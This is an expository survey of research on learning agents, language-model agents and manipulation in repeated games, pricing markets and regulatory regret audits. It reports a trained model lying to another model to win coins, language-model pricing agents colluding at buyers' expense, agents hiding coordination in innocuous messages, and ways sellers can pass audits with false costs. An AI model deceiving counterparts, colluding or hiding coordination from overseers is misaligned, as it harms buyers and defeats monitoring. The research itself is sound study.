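Ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models greedy in these games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves in three games. In every case, the models ended up defecting or claiming everything, though all had started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, which adds a reciprocity term to the learning rule. Pairs of these agents averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1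 for pairs trained without the term.

The most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sends a message and then states how many coins it wants. If both are honest and the winner takes all the coins, each averages a reward of 50 per round. The table compares agents trained on their own reward ("greedy"), on the sum of both rewards ("cooperative") and with Advantage Alignment.

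| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from full cooperation in exchange for much better protection. They also took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators.

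A harder test pits the agent against an opponent trained to exploit it. Piche and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by lying. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had the same result and cost about $300 in access fees. When the researchers instead trained a new model against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new model learned to cooperate.

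These experiments weaken one objection to the research on shaping, which is that M-FOS and Shaper needed to practice on one fresh learner after another, and a controller can rarely do that with people or companies. Anyone with access to a language model that has fixed weights and no stored memory can practice on it this way before the encounter that matters, because every new conversation starts from the same point.

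The defense is less reliable than the attack. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and in all three attempts to train an Olmo model with the same settings, the model ended up producing malformed text. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

### Wording, scale and newer models

Small changes in the prompt can matter more than the opponent's strategy. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to play strategically and maximize their payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, giving the same instructions as either a plain paragraph or a descriptive bulleted list. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The largest effect of format was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5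 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Against fixed opponents, switching from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average, so play between two copies magnified the difference. The format of past rounds in the prompt mattered much less.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round against a player who always cooperates when its instructions were in a table rather than a paragraph. Payoffs against such a player range only from 3 to 5, so the format alone turned full cooperation into full defection. Whether a model exploits an unconditional cooperator therefore depends partly on the prompt, and the rankings of Qwen, Llama and the others might well change with different wording. The shaping results are less sensitive to the prompt.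 New prompts changed how the Gemma models started out, but training mostly led them to the same outcome.

It is harder to say how larger and newer models would fare. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95.4% of the time in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, and that the rate fell to 83.0% when the group included persistent defectors. That lower rate includes the defectors' own moves, so it doesn't measure how much less the other agents cooperated. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), LLMs played a hide-and-seek game against an opponent that models how other agents learn. Neither larger LLMs nor more reasoning effort steadily improved the results.

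None of these experiments used the most capable models of late 2026 or shaped a large model through its own training. A stronger model would probably reject the false claim that scissors beat rock. But most of the tests allow only two moves and no conversation, and GPT-OSS-120B lost its coins by believing what the other agent told it. In a negotiation over a real contract, an agent can make many more claims, and most of them are harder to check than the rules of rock-paper-scissors.

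## Learning agents in markets and as delegates

Sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon already use algorithms to set prices, and as Hartline notes, many marketplaces offer such algorithms to their users as products. Advertisers similarly enter a few figures on a website, such as what a click is worth, and an agent bids for them in a series of auctions. The person who sets up this learning agent can still act as a controller.

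### Giving one's own agent false payoffs

Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that users of no-regret agents are often better off entering false payoffs than true ones. This is so even though a no-regret agent does about as well as any fixed action would, judged by the payoffs its user enters.

One example is a Cournot duopoly. With the figures scaled up to whole numbers, the price is 120 minus the two firms' total output, and each firm's true cost is 60 per unit. Each firm enters a unit cost into its own agent, and the agents then play many rounds. In this type of game, the average play of any no-regret agents approaches the Nash equilibrium for the costs entered.

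| Costs entered by firms 1 and 2 | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 60 | 20, 20 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| 45, 60 | 30, 15 | 75 | 450 | 225 |
| 48, 48 | 24, 24 | 72 | 288 | 288 |

If firm 1 enters a cost of 45, its agent produces too much for the firm's true cost. That alone would lower firm 1's profit, but firm 2's agent learns to cut its output from 20 to 15, which more than makes up for the loss. Firm 1 earns 450, its Stackelberg value. The false cost has the same effect as publicly committing to produce 30 units, but firm 1 doesn't have to announce anything because firm 2's agent responds only to output.

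Firm 2 has the same temptation. In the equilibrium between the two users, both enter 48 and earn less than if both were honest. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to the prisoner's dilemma. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 80 to 72.

Lying has different effects in other games. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant action gains by misreporting its payoffs whenever the Stackelberg outcome differs from the honest equilibrium, provided the player has enough freedom in what it can report. In Conitzer's game, for example, the row player can tell its agent that Down always gives a higher payoff than Up. Its agent then learns to play Down, the other agent learns to play Right, and the row player earns 2 instead of 1. In games like matching pennies, a player can gain if it alone lies, but when both players choose their best lies, each earns the same as if both had been honest.

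A companion paper by the same researchers shows that the usual incentives in auctions reverse when users bid through learning agents. Bidders in second-price auctions normally do best by bidding their true values, but users gain by misreporting their values to their agents. In first-price auctions, where bidders normally gain by bidding less than their true values, users do best by telling their agents the truth. All these results are theorems about long-run averages, so they don't show how many advertisers or firms misreport to their software.

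### High prices without threats

Manipulation lowers the price in the duopoly, but it can also raise prices without any seller threatening another. Economists usually explain prices above the competitive level by saying either that sellers punish anyone who undercuts them or that some seller fails to maximize its profit. In a simulation by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning algorithms learned to punish undercutting without being told to.

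*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that neither explanation is necessary. Two sellers with no costs choose prices up to 1, for example in steps of 0.01. The buyer always buys one unit from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. A monopolist would charge 1, but in a Nash equilibrium of a single round neither seller charges more than 0.02.

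Suppose the first seller, the learner, uses any no-regret rule. The second seller, the controller, draws its price from the same distribution in every round and ignores what the learner charges, so it can't punish the learner for any price.

Even a controller that picks prices at random keeps prices high. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale in about 1 − p of the rounds and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its best price is 0.50, which earns it 0.25. The controller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.50, and earns 0.125 on average.

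If prices are continuous, the controller can use a better distribution. It never charges less than 1/e, or about 0.37, and it charges at least p with probability 0.37/p. The learner then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 on average at any price p from 0.37 to just below 1. The controller adjusts the distribution very slightly to make the highest of these prices the learner's best choice. The learner then makes the sale only when the controller charges 1, which happens in 37% of rounds. The controller makes the sale in the other 63%, at an average price of 0.58.

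| Controller's prices | Learner earns | Controller earns | Buyer pays on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | At most 0.02 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Best distribution | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the controller's best distribution for up to 200 price levels and found payoffs close to those in the last row. Their theorem is more general, but its bounds are much weaker. If the controller earns an average of c per round, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and earned at least c²/8 per round, so a no-regret learner earns at least about that much. For c = 0.37, this is only 0.017. The theorem shows that prices stay up however fine the price steps are, but the figure of 0.74 comes from computation.

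If the learner uses a no-swap-regret rule, the two algorithms form a Nash equilibrium, so neither seller could do better in the long run by switching algorithms. Prices do become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret rules. However, the proof's bound on the number of rounds grows as k^(3k) for k price levels and exceeds 10^78 for 20 levels, so the proof doesn't show that prices would become competitive within a useful time.

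### Who gains, and what to call it

The buyers lose and both sellers gain. The controller doesn't exploit the learner in any of the three senses of the word. It doesn't outscore the learner (with random prices, the learner earns twice as much), it doesn't beat its own Stackelberg value, and it leaves the learner far above the learner's security level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also reject the word "exploit" and describe the controller as "implicitly cooperating" with the learner.

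Researchers also disagree about whether to call this "collusion". Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that collusion requires at least two willing parties, and that here only the controller acts non-competitively. The learner only finds the best price for the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should. Others, including *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), use "algorithmic collusion" for any outcome with prices above the competitive level.

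The distinction matters in law because US courts generally require evidence of an agreement, so high prices that software reaches without communication are usually legal. It also affects what regulators should look for, because a search for punishments would miss the controller's fixed distribution. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can also lock in high prices without punishing each other.

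The best-known field evidence on algorithmic pricing comes from German petrol stations. As Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) report in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Assad and colleagues found that prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market switched to algorithmic pricing. *Learning to Charge More* adds that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had raised margins by matching prices to demand, margins should also have risen at stations without rivals. But the data don't show whether the algorithms used threats, manipulated each other or made mistakes. Simulations can't settle this either, because most use Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that there is no evidence that sellers widely use it.

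### Auditing prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing each seller's conduct separately. A seller passes if its swap regret is low, given what its rivals did. If all sellers pass, their average play is close to a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game, which the researchers treat as competitive. Low swap regret also makes a no-regret rule non-manipulable, so the test discourages software that a rival could lead into high prices.

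The seller's software logs three things in each round: the probability it gave to each price, the price it posted and how much it sold. The regulator doesn't need the source code or the rivals' prices. The test then works as follows:

1. It estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the software posts a price 10% of the time, each sale at that price counts as ten, and rounds with other prices count as zero. Over many rounds, this gives the right average.
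2. For each price the seller used, it finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains. The total is the estimated swap regret.
3. Because the regulator may not know the seller's costs, it repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result.
4. It adds a margin for error, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice the target.

A hotel that charges more on weekdays because business travelers pay more can pass, since the test is applied to each price separately. The learner in the example above also passes. The controller fails because it earned only 0.37, when it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner, whose price was almost 1. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) make this point in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, in reply to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues.

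Sellers that keep prices high through tit-for-tat also fail, because each would gain in any round by undercutting the other. Hartline, Long and Zhang consider all rules that minimize policy regret problematic for pricing, since such rules make cooperation possible, and cooperation between sellers comes at the buyers' expense.

An audit for external regret would be too weak, because sellers can pass it while charging high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which one seller leads any mean-based learner into high prices for a lasting share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet neither has external regret.

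The same paper removes the first test's awkward requirement that sellers sometimes post every possible price. The refined test instead counts missing data against the seller. For a price the seller didn't try, it assumes the highest sales that fit the data, usually the estimated sales at the nearest lower price the seller did try.

### Objections to the audit

The most serious problem is that a high price can look competitive for a seller with high costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang ran 100 simulations, each with a million rounds, of two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The table shows what the first seller would earn at different prices if the other charged 0.65.

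| First seller's cost | Price 0.50 | Price 0.55 | Price 0.60 | Price 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 (true cost) | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.169 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.110 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.115 |

At its true cost, the seller's best available price is 0.50, but at a cost of 0.25 it would be the 0.60 the seller actually charges. In the simulation, the test's estimate of regret was about 0.012 at the true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. A regulator using a cutoff of 0.006 would therefore catch this seller only if it could rule out costs as high as 0.30.

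Users can exploit the same gap by lying to their own agents. A seller that overstates its cost to its pricing software will get higher prices, and it will still pass the test if the false cost is plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest that software vendors could log the costs their customers enter, and that regulators should investigate which costs are reasonable in each market.

The test may also need a huge amount of data. With 20 possible prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05, 95% confidence, and software that sets random prices in 2% of its rounds, the bound in the refined paper is about 3 trillion rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the researchers recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

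A third objection is that sellers can fail the requirement by pricing badly, without manipulating anyone. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are readily available, so the requirement is not a heavy burden. In his 2026 note, Hartline adds that a regulator may be unable to tell a naive seller from a manipulative one and would then have to regulate both, which he concedes may be difficult.

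The alternatives also have weaknesses. Inspectors can learn little from the code of a neural network, and a trial run may miss the situations in which an algorithm raises prices. Regulators could also restrict the data that pricing algorithms use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this option, finding that when sellers update their prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on the information the algorithms use to set prices.

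In one simulation, a financial penalty reduced collusion among language-model pricing agents more than a warning in the prompt did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulated markets with DeepSeek-V3.1 and measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. With one of two prompts, the index averaged 0.57 over seven runs. A warning about monitoring lowered the average to 0.24, and a penalty on the agents' payoffs lowered it to 0.08. With the other prompt, the average was −0.17, below the competitive level, without either intervention.

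### Choices for those who deploy agents

Anyone who deploys an agent for repeated interactions has to decide whether it should keep learning during them. Other players can't teach bad habits to an agent whose behavior is fixed, and in a game like chicken its inability to adapt is an advantage. But opponents may be able to practice against it beforehand, as Piche and colleagues' small model did against GPT-OSS-120B.

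If the agent keeps learning, the best rule depends on whom it will play. A no-swap-regret rule is the cautious choice with strangers. A rule that compares whole strategies suits partners who return favors, but it leaves the agent open to extortion.

The risk of disclosing an agent's learning rule also depends on the rule. A controller that knows an agent is mean-based can plan around its moves, as the sellers and employers in earlier examples did. Disclosing a no-swap-regret rule is safer, because a single controller can get no more than about its Stackelberg value against it, however much the controller knows. Whether to keep the agent's payoffs private is a separate decision, and in the games of Zhang and colleagues, a learner can gain by hiding them.

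Disclosure can also be useful, because a partner has more reason to cooperate if it knows that the agent will reward cooperation and punish exploitation. This works only if the agent can detect when another agent is trying to exploit it.

### Cooperating only with cooperative learners

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between the agents' owners. They look for pairs of algorithms that give both owners good outcomes and that neither owner would want to replace. Their proposed algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, cooperates as long as the other agent appears to be learning to cooperate.

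The agent learns two strategies at once, one that maximizes the sum of both players' payoffs and one that minimizes the other player's payoff. It also keeps two models of the other agent. The first assumes that the other agent is learning to maximize the sum and sometimes explores at random. The second is fitted to the other agent's moves without assuming any goal. After each episode of 20 rounds, a statistical test compares how well the two models fit. If the first fits clearly worse, the agent punishes the other for one episode. The agent doesn't treat mistakes as defection if a beginner who was learning to cooperate might have made them.

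Clifton and Riché tested this in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate. They also punished a purely selfish learner, although this left both players with low payoffs. A third opponent, the exploiter, simulated the test and defected only when it expected to escape detection, but in the long run it also cooperated.

In shorter games, the result depended on how strict the test was. The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the agent's payoff first. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each player −2.

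| Agent's test | Against an agent with the same test | Against an exploiter that expects a lenient test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |
| Strict | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |

The strict test probably caused more mistaken punishments between cooperative agents, while the lenient one let the exploiter profit. But the exploiter did very badly when it wrongly expected leniency. An owner might therefore disclose the rule and keep the strictness of the test secret. In the equilibrium that Clifton and Riché computed for a larger version of this table, the first owner similarly randomizes, choosing the lenient test 88% of the time and the strict one 12%.

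The method assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs and that the owners have agreed on what to maximize. If agents had to rely on the payoffs their owners report, the owners would have a reason to lie, as Kolumbus and Nisan's firms do. Clifton and Riché leave this problem open.

Detection may be harder still among agents that communicate freely. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, define a field that studies threats arising from interactions between AI agents. They argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that agents can hide their coordination in messages that look harmless even to an observer who reads all of them. Their agenda deliberately covers threats not yet widely observed, so it provides little evidence of how common such coordination is.

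A regret audit can detect collusion arranged through hidden messages, because it examines prices instead of communication. Two sellers that secretly agree on a high price still have swap regret, since either could earn more by undercutting the other. Learning tit-for-tat has no such safeguard when two other agents conspire against it, because it assesses whether a single opponent's moves look cooperative.
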